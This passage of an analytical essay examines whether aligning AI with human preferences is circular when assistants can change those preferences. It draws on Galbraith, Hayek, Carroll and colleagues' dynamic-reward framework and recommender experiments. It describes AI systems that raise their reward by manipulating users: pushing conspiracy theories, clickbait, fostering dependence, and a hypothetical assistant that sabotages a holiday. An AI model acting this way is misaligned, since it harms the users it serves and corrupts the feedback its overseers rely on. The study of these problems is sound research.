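The story makes it hard to believe that any system could be neutral. But the essay goes further and denies any difference in kind between videos that leave someone's interests intact and videos that corrupt them. This doesn't follow, because even if every video affects someone's interests, only some may corrupt them, just as all food affects the body but only some of it is poisonous.

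### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that producers create

Economists had a similar dispute in the 1950s, when they commonly justified producing more goods by pointing out that people wanted them. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) objected that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." He argued that production creates wants actively, through advertising, and passively, because people come to want what their neighbours buy.

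He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Other people would have every reason to help him get these things. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he should get rid of some demons instead of buying more goods.

Galbraith allowed that there can be an excellent case for satisfying wants with frivolous or even immoral origins. He objected to justifying a process by its satisfaction of wants that it created. He therefore concluded only that economists can't assume people are better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one. Similarly, no one can assume that the woman is better off in December, with her rating of 8, than she was in January, though she may be.

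He also concluded, more boldly, that the wants advertising can create are not very urgent. He pointed out that a hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him he needs food.

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. He thought that probably only the needs for food, shelter and sex are innate. He hadn't developed his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope by himself, and nobody would want novels if no one had written any. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and they employ writers to help. Hayek argued that if learned wants had little value, music, painting and books would have little value too.

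This refutes the bolder conclusion, since a want can matter a great deal to people even if they learned it from the producers who satisfy it. Hayek thought he had refuted the modest conclusion too, but his example is less convincing there. A school that teaches children to love poetry can't defend its lessons just by pointing out that they now love it, because a school that taught them to love slot machines could say the same. It has to explain what poetry does for them, which it usually can. Similarly, a defender of the planning assistant could point out that the woman sleeps better or has more free evenings, but it wouldn't be enough to say that she has come to like its plans.

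Hayek also argued that Galbraith's wording suggested producers determine what people want, when they only influence it. Each producer's efforts compete with those of all the others, and consumers choose among the results. Even someone under pressure from a single producer would soon learn more from other people's example. But Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could "deliberately determine" what consumers will want.

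### An influencer that adapts to one person

An AI assistant differs from the advertisers of 1961 in three ways that weaken the protections Hayek relied on.

A chatbot can adapt to its user by trying another argument as soon as the user objects, whereas a magazine advertisement repeats the same pitch to a reader who has already rejected it.

It is also personal. The assistant may have learned that the woman feels guilty about her garage, and no one else sees what it tells her. She and her friends can laugh together at the billboards they all see, but they can't easily do that with a conversation her friends know nothing about.

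Finally, developers can train an AI system on how users respond to it. An advertiser learns from sales figures which campaign worked. A developer who trains on users' ratings reinforces whatever in the answers raised approval, even if nobody at the company knows what it was. Hayek's concession was about producers who act deliberately, but training can have the same effect without anyone planning it.

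Competition may also protect people less. A brewery and a bicycle maker encourage a man to want different things, but language models from different companies tend to favour similar values, so a woman who compares three assistants may find that all three recommend a productive Saturday. This matters on Hayek's own account, because *The Meaning of Competition* describes competition as a process that forms people's opinions about what is best and cheapest. Two assistants with different ideas of a good weekend could help her find out what she likes, but she would learn much less from two that agreed.

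None of this shows that AI systems determine what people want. Eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot hardly changed people's opinions in the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. The woman's sister can also still call her and ask where she has been. But Galbraith's modest conclusion doesn't require AI systems to have that much power. If the assistant produced even one point of the four-point rise, the rise overstates how much better it has served her.

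### Standards for a role in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the first premise of the circularity argument. They think matching preferences is a reasonable aim for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people readily trade price against quality or time against comfort. But they think it is a poor aim for an assistant that helps someone for years, because that person's preferences will change.

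One solution they consider is to align AI with informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew more. If the woman wants to spend Saturday clearing the gutters because she wrongly believes they are blocked, the assistant can tell her they aren't. But a person's preferences can also change without her becoming better informed. Someone who gradually goes from loving long lunches to loving completed to-do lists hasn't learned a new fact about lunches, so neither preference is the more informed one.

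They propose to align each system with standards suited to its role. For a general assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant, which they describe roughly as follows:

- It doesn't assume that it knows for certain what a person wants, or that what she wants in one setting is what she wants in another.
- When options are hard to compare, it helps her choose well without pretending to know which is best.
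- It respects her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and it leaves room for them to change without manipulating them.
- It takes account of other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

These standards let a reviewer judge the assistant without relying on how pleased the woman was in December. The reviewer could read a year of the assistant's plans and check whether it ever offered a loosely planned weekend, whether it mentioned that nine tasks would leave no time for lunch, and whether it presented its own guesses as her wishes.

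Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that training from human feedback already works more like this than its usual description suggests. Developers typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy receiving it, so the ratings are evidence about whether the answer meets a standard. This is a fair description of paid raters with written instructions, but a user who clicks thumbs-up has no instructions and is judging the answer to her own question.

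Another proposal keeps people's values as the target but asks for the reasons behind them as well as a ranking. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Julia Li (2026) describes Edelman and colleagues' distinction between thin and thick values. A thin value comes with little or no reason why it should guide anyone, while a thick value includes a justification that other people can examine. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system aligned with thin values may serve wants that arose from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. For example, a woman who says "I like packed weekends" is expressing a thin value. "Packed weekends leave my weekday evenings free for my sister" is thicker because it gives a reason, which she could check against her diary. But an AI assistant can supply reasons as easily as wishes, so having a reason protects her only if she checks it.

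Standards for a role also have drawbacks. If the woman had said no three times to lunch with her sister, an assistant that kept suggesting it would be nagging her, even if the aim was to help. The words "without manipulating them" also don't specify which kinds of influence count as manipulation. Someone also has to write the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them. Li points out that such negotiation burdens the groups who take part and may favour those who already have the institutions to organize it.

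### The people who write the principles

AI companies currently write the standards mostly themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets out the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude.

The document distinguishes helping people from pleasing them. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider a user's long-term wellbeing as well as her requests, and to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. They accept the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may endorse relying on Claude if she doesn't want to learn programming, but may not if she has said that she wants to improve. They also ask Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. They want it to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people that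 nudging them could affect a whole society.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, also forbids the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, and it treats selective emphasis as a form of steering.

The test of what a person would endorse on reflection can bring the circularity back. If the woman reflected in December on how much she relies on the assistant, she would judge it by the standards she holds then. She might endorse her reliance because a year of packed weekends has led her to admire people who get a lot done.

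Another test in the constitution is less exposed to this problem. Askell and colleagues count it as a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset to find out. An assistant can apply this test before it has influenced the person. In January, the woman would probably have objected to a plan to make her enjoy chores. But the test only catches influence that the system is aware of attempting, so it would miss an assistant that fills an empty Saturday because its template has nine lines.

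AI can also influence the values of the people who write Claude's constitution. Several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text. If an earlier Claude slightly favoured certain values, its wording may have carried them into the principles that Anthropic uses to train the next one. Users' tastes can also influence the writers through Anthropic's revenue. According to the constitution, Claude is central to the company's commercial success, so if customers came to prefer flattering assistants, that preference would affect revenue even if Anthropic never trained on user ratings.

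But Hayek's point about novels applies to authors as well as readers. A principle isn't wrong just because an AI helped to phrase it. It matters more whether people can assess the principle by something the models didn't shape, and to a large extent they can. Askell and colleagues appeal to beliefs people held long before chatbots about being a good presence in someone's life, for instance that flattery is corrosive and moralizing is disrespectful. The outside reviewers included a priest and a bishop, and Anthropic published the full text, so critics who never use Claude can object to it.

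Written principles make an AI system depend less on preferences it may have changed, but they also make it depend more on the values of the few people who write them, however independent those people are. The writers concede that their approach isn't fully neutral between ethical positions. Someone who values obedience to tradition above independent thinking would write a different document. Li cites a study by Bergman and colleagues in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI, and their rules differed from those of developers.

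### When a person disagrees with herself

In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue that people are not aligned even with themselves. In their simplified picture, a person has parts with different goals, a view of the world that the parts share, and some process that turns what the parts want into action. If they are right, it is a mistake to treat what the woman wants as a single thing, as the argument so far has done.

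The picture shows how an assistant could raise approval without creating any new want. Suppose one part of the woman wants order and gives a packed weekend +1, while another wants company and gives it −1. If the part that wants order has weight $w$, and the other has the rest, her overall verdict is

$$w\cdot(+1)+(1-w)\cdot(-1)=2w-1.$$

With $w=0.4$ the verdict is −0.2, and she turns the plan down. With $w=0.7$ it is +0.4, and she accepts it. Each part of her still rates the plan as it did before, and only the weight has changed. The assistant might have caused this just by mentioning the garage every Friday and her sister only when the woman asked. Someone who looked for wants that the assistant had created, as Galbraith did with advertisers, would find none, because the woman has always had a tidy side.

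In a similar example from Kulveit and Hadshar, a user asks an assistant for help being more productive at work. Friends, family, sport and art all compete with work for the user's attention, so making the user care less about them would help, at least for a while. A clever system might understand that the user doesn't really want this and do it anyway, because it is aligned with the request.

A developer could avoid this by having the system serve the person's parts directly rather than follow the request, and settle conflicts between them better than the person does. Kulveit and Hadshar think this can go wrong too. In their example, someone asks for a nice holiday destination to visit with a partner. The system simulates years of the user's inner dialogue, concludes that the user would eventually want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. The example also shows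 a risk of relying on what people would endorse on reflection, because the system does the reflecting.

Asking the woman how she would like her conflicts resolved doesn't settle the matter, since she may be divided about that too. Bargaining between the parts has a subtler flaw. Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that some values take more computation to work out than others, and that the simpler ones could gain an advantage. An assistant can plan for "finish nine tasks" more easily than for "lose track of the time with my sister". It could therefore favour the part of her that wants to finish tasks, even if nothing in its training rewarded influence.

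People often strengthen one side of a person who is torn. A friend who remarks that the woman hasn't seen her sister since March is doing this, and the woman may well be grateful, so it can't be wrong in itself. But helping her do what part of her already wanted doesn't by itself justify what the assistant did, because a friend who keeps offering cigarettes to someone trying to quit could say the same.

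### Which charges survive

The objection that approval no longer tests the system holds for some questions but not others. If the assistant tells the woman when her train leaves and she catches it, her satisfaction is good evidence that the answer was right, because the timetable doesn't depend on her tastes. Her satisfaction is much weaker evidence that the assistant advised her well on how to spend her Saturdays, because that does depend on her tastes.

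A developer could estimate how much an assistant raises its own ratings by changing users' preferences. It would ask new users and people who have used the assistant for a year to rate the same weekend plans. If new users rated packed weekends 4 on average and long-standing users rated them 8, the assistant's influence might account for up to four points of the difference. Some of the difference would arise because people who disliked such weekends had stopped using the assistant, so the developer would have to assign people to assistants at random and keep track of those who left.

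The charge that an AI system gains from influencing people is true only of some designs, depending on the system's objective, which developers can change. The charge doesn't follow from the circularity argument, whose premises would apply equally to a printed calendar with nine lines for every Saturday. Such a calendar can change its owner's habits, but it gains nothing by doing so.

Human preferences change, but this alone doesn't make aligning AI with them circular. A tailor who makes clothes for a growing child also has to adjust to changes, and this isn't circular because the tailor doesn't make the child grow. But the child's parents know that the new clothes should fit the bigger child. If a woman's preferences change between January and December, it is less obvious that an assistant should serve the later ones rather than the earlier ones. More data about her preferences wouldn't settle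 this, since it would only confirm that they had changed.

Finally, no preferences are free of influence, but this is a poor objection to AI in particular, because it applies equally to parents, teachers and novelists. It does mean that a developer can't answer the other objections by serving whatever the woman would have wanted if nothing had influenced her. Without the assistant, her job, her sister and her neighbours would still have influenced what she wanted. A developer who wants to respect her values therefore has to decide which influences on them are acceptable.

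## Which preferences an AI should serve when it can change them

An assistant that plans the woman's next Saturday has to go by her January ratings, her December ratings or some combination of the two. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formulated this choice mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and compared eight objectives an AI system could pursue when a person's preferences change. They found that each one either can reward the system for changing people in questionable ways or makes it so cautious that it often does nothing.

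### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually model a system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a rule for how actions change the world, and one fixed reward function. The system needs a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over a number of steps called the horizon. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method, points out that people's preferences constantly drift. A single fixed reward function therefore fits them badly.

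Carroll and colleagues add the person to the model. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, such as a full or an empty calendar.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and mood.
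- $A$ is the set of actions the system can take.
- $T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to the world state $s'$ and the cognitive state $\theta'$.
- $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

Because $T$ covers both the world and the person, planning nine tasks can change the woman as well as her calendar. Every cognitive state has its own reward function, so each version of her can score any weekend. For example, her January self can rate a Saturday in December.

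A person's $\theta$ can change without her values changing. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available technique would learn from her at a given time, and such techniques also pick up hunger, biases and passing moods. If the woman rates every plan low because she has the flu, her reward function has changed.

Even with a single reward function that treats the person's mind as one more part of the world, someone has to decide which version of her scores each step. Her current self could do the scoring, but this option has serious problems.

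Sometimes the choice between earlier and later preferences makes no difference. If the woman wanted her gutters cleared in January and still wants it in December, the assistant can arrange it without deciding which preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

To say that a system influenced someone, one also needs something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if her cognitive states would develop differently under it:

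$$P(\theta_0,\theta_1,\ldots\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\theta_1,\ldots\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person. This includes influence that is only a side effect, so the system doesn't have to intend the change or even represent the person's mind.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows:

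| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each made at the time of the step. The first influence scores −100 because natural Bob judges it, and each later one scores 100 because Bob is a believer by then. Over $n$ steps, constant influence totals $-100+100(n-1)$ and inaction totals $10n$. Over two steps the totals are 0 for influence and 20 for inaction, so the system should leave Bob alone. Over three steps they are 100 and 30, and influence keeps the higher total over any longer period.

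The verdict changes with the version of Bob who judges. These are the totals over three steps:

| Judge | Influence at every step | No influence | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 | influence |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 | inaction |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 | influence |

Judging policies by Bob's initial preferences seems to protect him only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had already been a believer when the system learned his preferences, the best policy by that standard would be to keep him one. If he then lost interest, the system would win him back against his current wishes. Relearning his preferences periodically might not help, because as a believer he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

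One could object that the numbers are wrong. If natural Bob dreads becoming a believer, his −100 should become more negative as the number of steps grows, until influencing him is no longer worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers to protect himself, natural Bob could strengthen his again, and this could continue without end.

The intuition that natural Bob's preferences should take priority also depends on the details of the story. Suppose instead that Diana is lying tired on the couch with her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she wants them, even for times when she is tired. The payoffs are the same as Bob's, yet many people would side with the energized Diana and against the influenced Bob. If they are right about both, no formula based only on the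 payoffs can give the right answer in both cases.

### Eight objectives

In the table below, $r_\theta(t)$ is the score the person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives step $t$, and $H$ is the horizon. When the outcome depends on chance, the system maximizes the expected total.

| Objective | What the system aims for | Why it seems reasonable | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | highest $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards making Bob a believer |
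| Final reward | highest $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays after a single step |
| Initial reward | highest $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Later preferences don't count, so there seems to be no reason to change them | Can hold people to old preferences, or lead them into lives they come to dislike |
| Natural-shifts reward | highest $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,r_\theta(t)$ | People also change without AI | Gives up on helping them change for the better, and can still influence them badly |
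| Constrained real-time reward | highest $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ among policies that don't influence the person | Rules out influence altogether | Rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | highest $r_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
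| Privileged reward | highest $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | One version of the person, perhaps a calm and well-informed one, may judge best | Someone has to choose that version, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | a policy no version of the person rates below inaction, and that can't be improved for one version without a loss to another | No version is worse off than without the system | Often leaves only inaction |

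Several of these objectives resemble current practice. Training a recommender system over long periods to maximize clicks comes close to using real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training from human feedback resembles using final reward, because a rater judges an answer after reading it. If the answer wins her over by flattery, it still counts as good.

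A developer would come close to optimizing initial reward by learning a user's preferences once and then training a chatbot on long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot built this way for a user named Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own.

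These comparisons are loose. They assume, for example, that the system's data reveal each person's cognitive state, and they depend on what counts as a step. If a whole answer counts as one step, training from human feedback looks myopic instead.

### The would-be poet

Carroll and colleagues show that a system optimizing initial reward can still change people, even though this objective seems the safest way to avoid influence because the system can't improve its score by making the person easier to please. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. To serve that ambition, his AI assistant could motivate him to become one, even though he would dislike the life once he did.

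An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences encourages him to write, because the ambitious Derek gives a poet's life a high score. This turns him into someone who gives the same life −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his initial preferences. His unhappiness is a side effect of pursuing the outcome he first wanted, which also changes what he wants.

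Natural-shifts reward leads to the same advice, because Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet without the assistant. Under real-time reward, the assistant leaves him alone, because the unhappy years count. So real-time reward gives the right result for Derek but the wrong one for Bob, while initial reward does the opposite, at least if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

Derek's case may not be a failure. Some people knowingly choose work that makes them miserable because they think it is worth doing, and a friend who talked Derek out of poetry to make him happier might be doing him a disservice. Either way, the example shows that an AI can serve someone's initial preferences and still change them.

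Real-time reward has another flaw, which doesn't depend on intuitions about conspiracy theories. Suppose a person initially gives 5 points to a step in which the system does nothing and 0 to one in which it influences her. Once influenced, she gives both higher scores, 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing her. She prefers to be left alone both before and after. But the system gets only 5 points per step by doing nothing and 20 per step by keeping her influenced, so it influences her anyway.

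A defender of real-time reward could argue that her life has improved because 20 is more than 5, but this assumes that a point means the same to both selves. The second self may just score everything higher, like a teacher who gives everyone high marks. Even if the points are comparable, Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a judgment that all versions of the person share.

### Influence that every version would accept

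ParetoUD avoids comparing points between different versions of a person. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that each version rate a policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for the rest.

Suppose only the January and December versions of the woman matter. Her rating of a loose weekend fell from 8 to 5 over the year. If she rates an unplanned weekend 5 in January and 4 in December, the loose weekend passes, because both versions prefer it to no plan. The packed weekend fails because, although she rates it 8 in December, she rates it only 4 in January, when an unplanned weekend gets 5.

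ParetoUD allows the system to change people, which a ban on influence would not. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system can persuade Taylor to become either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the system persuade Taylor to take up either career, but doesn't let it do nothing.

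Kanwal and Tran write that inaction is always Pareto-unambiguously desirable, which overstates the problem. Inaction always passes the first test, because the test compares it with itself, but it fails the second in Taylor's case. Their broader complaint is still fair, since one dissenting version of the person is enough to block a policy. ParetoUD recommends inaction for both Bob and Diana, and people who think Diana needs a nudge will find it too cautious.

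### Long and short horizons

If planning ahead lets a system profit from changing people, a developer might simply stop it from planning far ahead. Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects of a longer horizon:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps.
- It leaves more time for the benefits of influence to exceed the cost of bringing it about.
- It reveals long-term costs that a system with a short horizon would ignore.

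They prove a theorem about the second effect. It covers a finite world without chance and a person with two possible reward functions, whom one particular action changes permanently. Let $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ be the average real-time reward per step that some policy can earn after the change, and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ the best average that any policy can earn without it. If

$$\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}>\varepsilon$$

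for some positive $\varepsilon$, then every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough.

Changing someone loses a limited amount of reward, while the gain from the change keeps growing. Suppose the change loses 500 points and afterwards raises the reward from 10 to 11 points per step. The extra points make up for the loss after 500 steps, and every later step adds to the net gain. However small the gain per step, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile.

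The theorem doesn't cover Bob, who returns to his natural state when the system does nothing, so his case needs a separate calculation. The theorem also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, since a tutor whose pupil comes to love reading could meet the same condition.

A short horizon doesn't stop a system from influencing its users either. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline earns more reward than an honest one at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with everything the system recommends. Suppose each honest headline earns a reward of 5, while clickbait earns 7 once and every recommendation after it earns 2. A system that looks one step ahead compares 7 with 5 and chooses clickbait. One that looks two steps ahead compares 9 with 10 and chooses honest headlines. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

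But a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn how to create an addiction, which takes more than one step. Influence can also be the better policy only at intermediate horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence earns more in total only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested the system at 5 and 20 steps would miss the problem.

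It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A recommender can seem to choose one step at a time and still end up with the policy that a long-horizon planner would have found. This happens if it picks each video by the predicted length of the user's whole session, the developer keeps retraining it on the sessions that result, and its predictions become accurate.

### Penalizing shifts in preferences

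*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) earlier proposed a more practical method. Before releasing a new recommender, a company would use records of users' past choices to train a model that predicts how their preferences change. It would then use the model to simulate how the new recommender would shift users' preferences, and compare those shifts with ones it considers safe.

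The researchers used two standards of safety, the user's initial preferences and their "natural" shift, meaning how her preferences would develop if she saw random recommendations. They then trained a recommender to choose items that she would find engaging under her current preferences, her initial ones and the ones she would have developed naturally. They combined all three in the hope that each would limit the harm from optimizing for the others.

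They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. All users started near the same point. Their choices were more predictable in certain other parts of the circle, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting their preferences there. The table shows average totals for recommenders that looked one step ahead and for those that planned over the whole interaction.

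| Engagement judged by | One step, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | One step, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender was the most engaging, but it changed users' preferences so much that their earlier selves would have got almost nothing from its choices. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, although it is about 30% and would matter to a company that depends on advertising. The higher sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize it.

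Companies can't observe users' preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the test with preferences estimated from choices. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but missed much of the harm, putting the total for an unpenalized long-horizon recommender at 7.17 when it was really 3.36. The researchers had also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so the results show that the method can reduce manipulation but don't show how much of it real recommenders cause.

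### What "no AI" can mean

Influence in the 2024 framework and natural shifts in the 2022 method both depend on a comparison with life without the system. The 2022 paper describes an ideal version of that life, in which a user has access to all content, can process all of it and fully controls how her preferences develop. Random recommendations are a crude substitute, since people don't find books or friends at random. In the clickbait example, the 2024 paper treats ordinary news as "doing nothing", a choice it describes as somewhat arbitrary.

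The comparison becomes harder once most people use AI. For the woman's assistant, "no AI" could mean at least three things:

- *This assistant stays silent.* Her colleagues and neighbours keep theirs, so she still lives among people who expect a weekend to have something to show for it.
- *She is as she was before she started using it.* This ignores everything else that has happened to her since, including a new job.
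- *Nobody has AI.* This would capture the full effect, but no one can observe such a world any longer.

Suppose her rating of packed weekends rose from 4 to 8, but would have reached 6 even if her assistant had said nothing, because she saw her neighbours packing their weekends with their own assistants' encouragement. Her assistant then added two points, while AI as a whole added four. A company that measured only the effect of each assistant on its own user could truthfully report that each of its products had a small influence, even if all of them together had changed people's preferences a lot.

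A system can also meet the requirement of unambiguous desirability by making people dependent on it, so that life without it gets worse. After a year, the woman may be so out of practice at planning that an unplanned weekend would go badly, and both versions of her would rate it 3. The packed weekend, rated 4 and 8, would then pass the test it failed before.

Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and they advise more caution about influence in the cases where defining it is hardest. A company could partly approximate inaction by randomly withholding some features from some users, but those users would still live among people who have those features.

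### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Kanwal and Tran have since extended the framework to try to specify more fully which changes a system may bring about. They separate a person's beliefs about the world from her preferences, so that correcting a mistake can be distinguished from changing a taste. They also separate what the system does from how designers have arranged the interaction. A template with nine lines is part of that arrangement, and the company is responsible for it even if the assistant never learned to fill Saturdays.

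In their model, the system tries to improve the person's estimated well-being but may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints. One is inner coherence. Her immediate wants, goals, identity and values mustn't conflict too much over time:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(t)\le\varepsilon_{\text{coh}},$$

where $D_{\text{coh}}(t)$ measures the conflict at step $t$, $\gamma$ can give distant conflicts less weight, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the limit. Another is reflective endorsement, which limits how much the person regrets the whole course of events when she looks back at the end.

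Both constraints, coherence and reflective endorsement, have gaps. The woman's preferences would become more coherent if she stopped caring about her sister, because her wish to finish nine tasks would no longer conflict with anything. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since Bob the believer looks back without regret. Kanwal and Tran want further constraints to guard against manipulation and keep people's beliefs grounded in evidence, and these would have to rule out Bob's case. The proposal is theoretical, and someone would still have to choose the limits.

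Another option is to combine the values of several versions of a person. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that people should choose by a weighted sum of their past, present and future values. In Bob's case, if the believer gets weight $w$ and natural Bob gets the rest, each step of influence scores $200w-100$ and each step of inaction scores $10-110w$. Influence scores higher when $w$ exceeds about 0.35. The method's answer therefore depends on how much weight the believer should get, which was the original question. Carroll and colleagues add that someone who reconsiders the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

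Tomašev and colleagues also model how an assistant can slow a change in a person's values without any incentive to do so. The assistant keeps a record $M$ of the user's values that lags behind her actual values $V$, and its behaviour pulls her towards the record by $\alpha(M-V)$ at each step. If $M$ is 8, $V$ is now 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the pull is 0.6 points back towards her old value. They assume this pull and haven't measured it, but the model makes it plausible that an assistant could slow a change just by acting on out-of-date information. They also explore the effects on whole populations, including the risk of lock-in.

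A person may also be finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how a system can infer the preferences of someone who is still discovering them and so acts on them imperfectly. The woman's rating might be rising because she has discovered that she likes busy weekends, not because the assistant made her like them.

Better learning doesn't necessarily make a system safe either. The forum post *Learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces a 2020 paper on learning reward functions, warns that even a process that starts with a guess and updates it with evidence can let an AI manipulate what it learns.

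### Why there may still be acceptable answers

Carroll and colleagues prove the theorem about long horizons for a narrow class of cases. They also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any chosen objective if the state includes the whole history. Researchers can therefore use existing mathematics to express any of the eight answers, but not to choose between them.

The paper uses examples to show that the objectives can fail. One example is enough for that, but it doesn't show how often an objective would fail with real people. Calling an outcome a failure is also partly a moral judgment, as the paper says of its own verdicts. The analysis doesn't prove that no better objective exists, and only suggests that there may be no definitive one.

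The strongest reason to expect this is the comparison of Bob and Diana, whose payoffs are identical. But the comparison assumes that the payoffs leave out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing people to score the change itself as well as the system's actions. Diana might welcome becoming someone who exercises, while Bob would object to becoming a believer. The two cases would then differ in the model too. Scoring the change wouldn't settle everything, because Bob's opinion of it could depend on when the system asked him.

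The paper still argues for cautious optimism, because people already help one another without a theory of which preferences to serve. Parents, teachers and friends give advice that partly changes the people who receive it, and they mostly do so in ways that everyone involved finds acceptable. Societies also hold elections, even though mathematicians have proved that no voting system can have every desirable property. An AI assistant might likewise make reasonable compromises, even if no policy is best for every version of its user.

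The comparison with human helpers has limits. A friend who notices that the woman has stopped seeing her sister can reconsider her advice, and she earns nothing from the woman's busy weekends. Carroll and colleagues assumed that designers care only about users' welfare and know exactly how users' preferences will change. In practice, companies have to estimate those changes, and they often make more money when people keep using the product.

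## What makes a change of values legitimate

Knowing how the woman's preferences changed between January and December may help to decide which ones an assistant should serve. People who have learned to love novels or children often say they have grown, while people who have left a cult may say someone manipulated them. If developers could tell growth from manipulation, they would know which influences to avoid without ranking her earlier and later selves.

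### Three people who come to love jazz

The alignment researcher Nora Ammann develops this idea in a series of essays, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. In her main example, jazz bores Daniel so much that he falls asleep at a concert. But he suspects that he is missing something, because a friend loves it. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves it too. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but after joining a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members feel the same.

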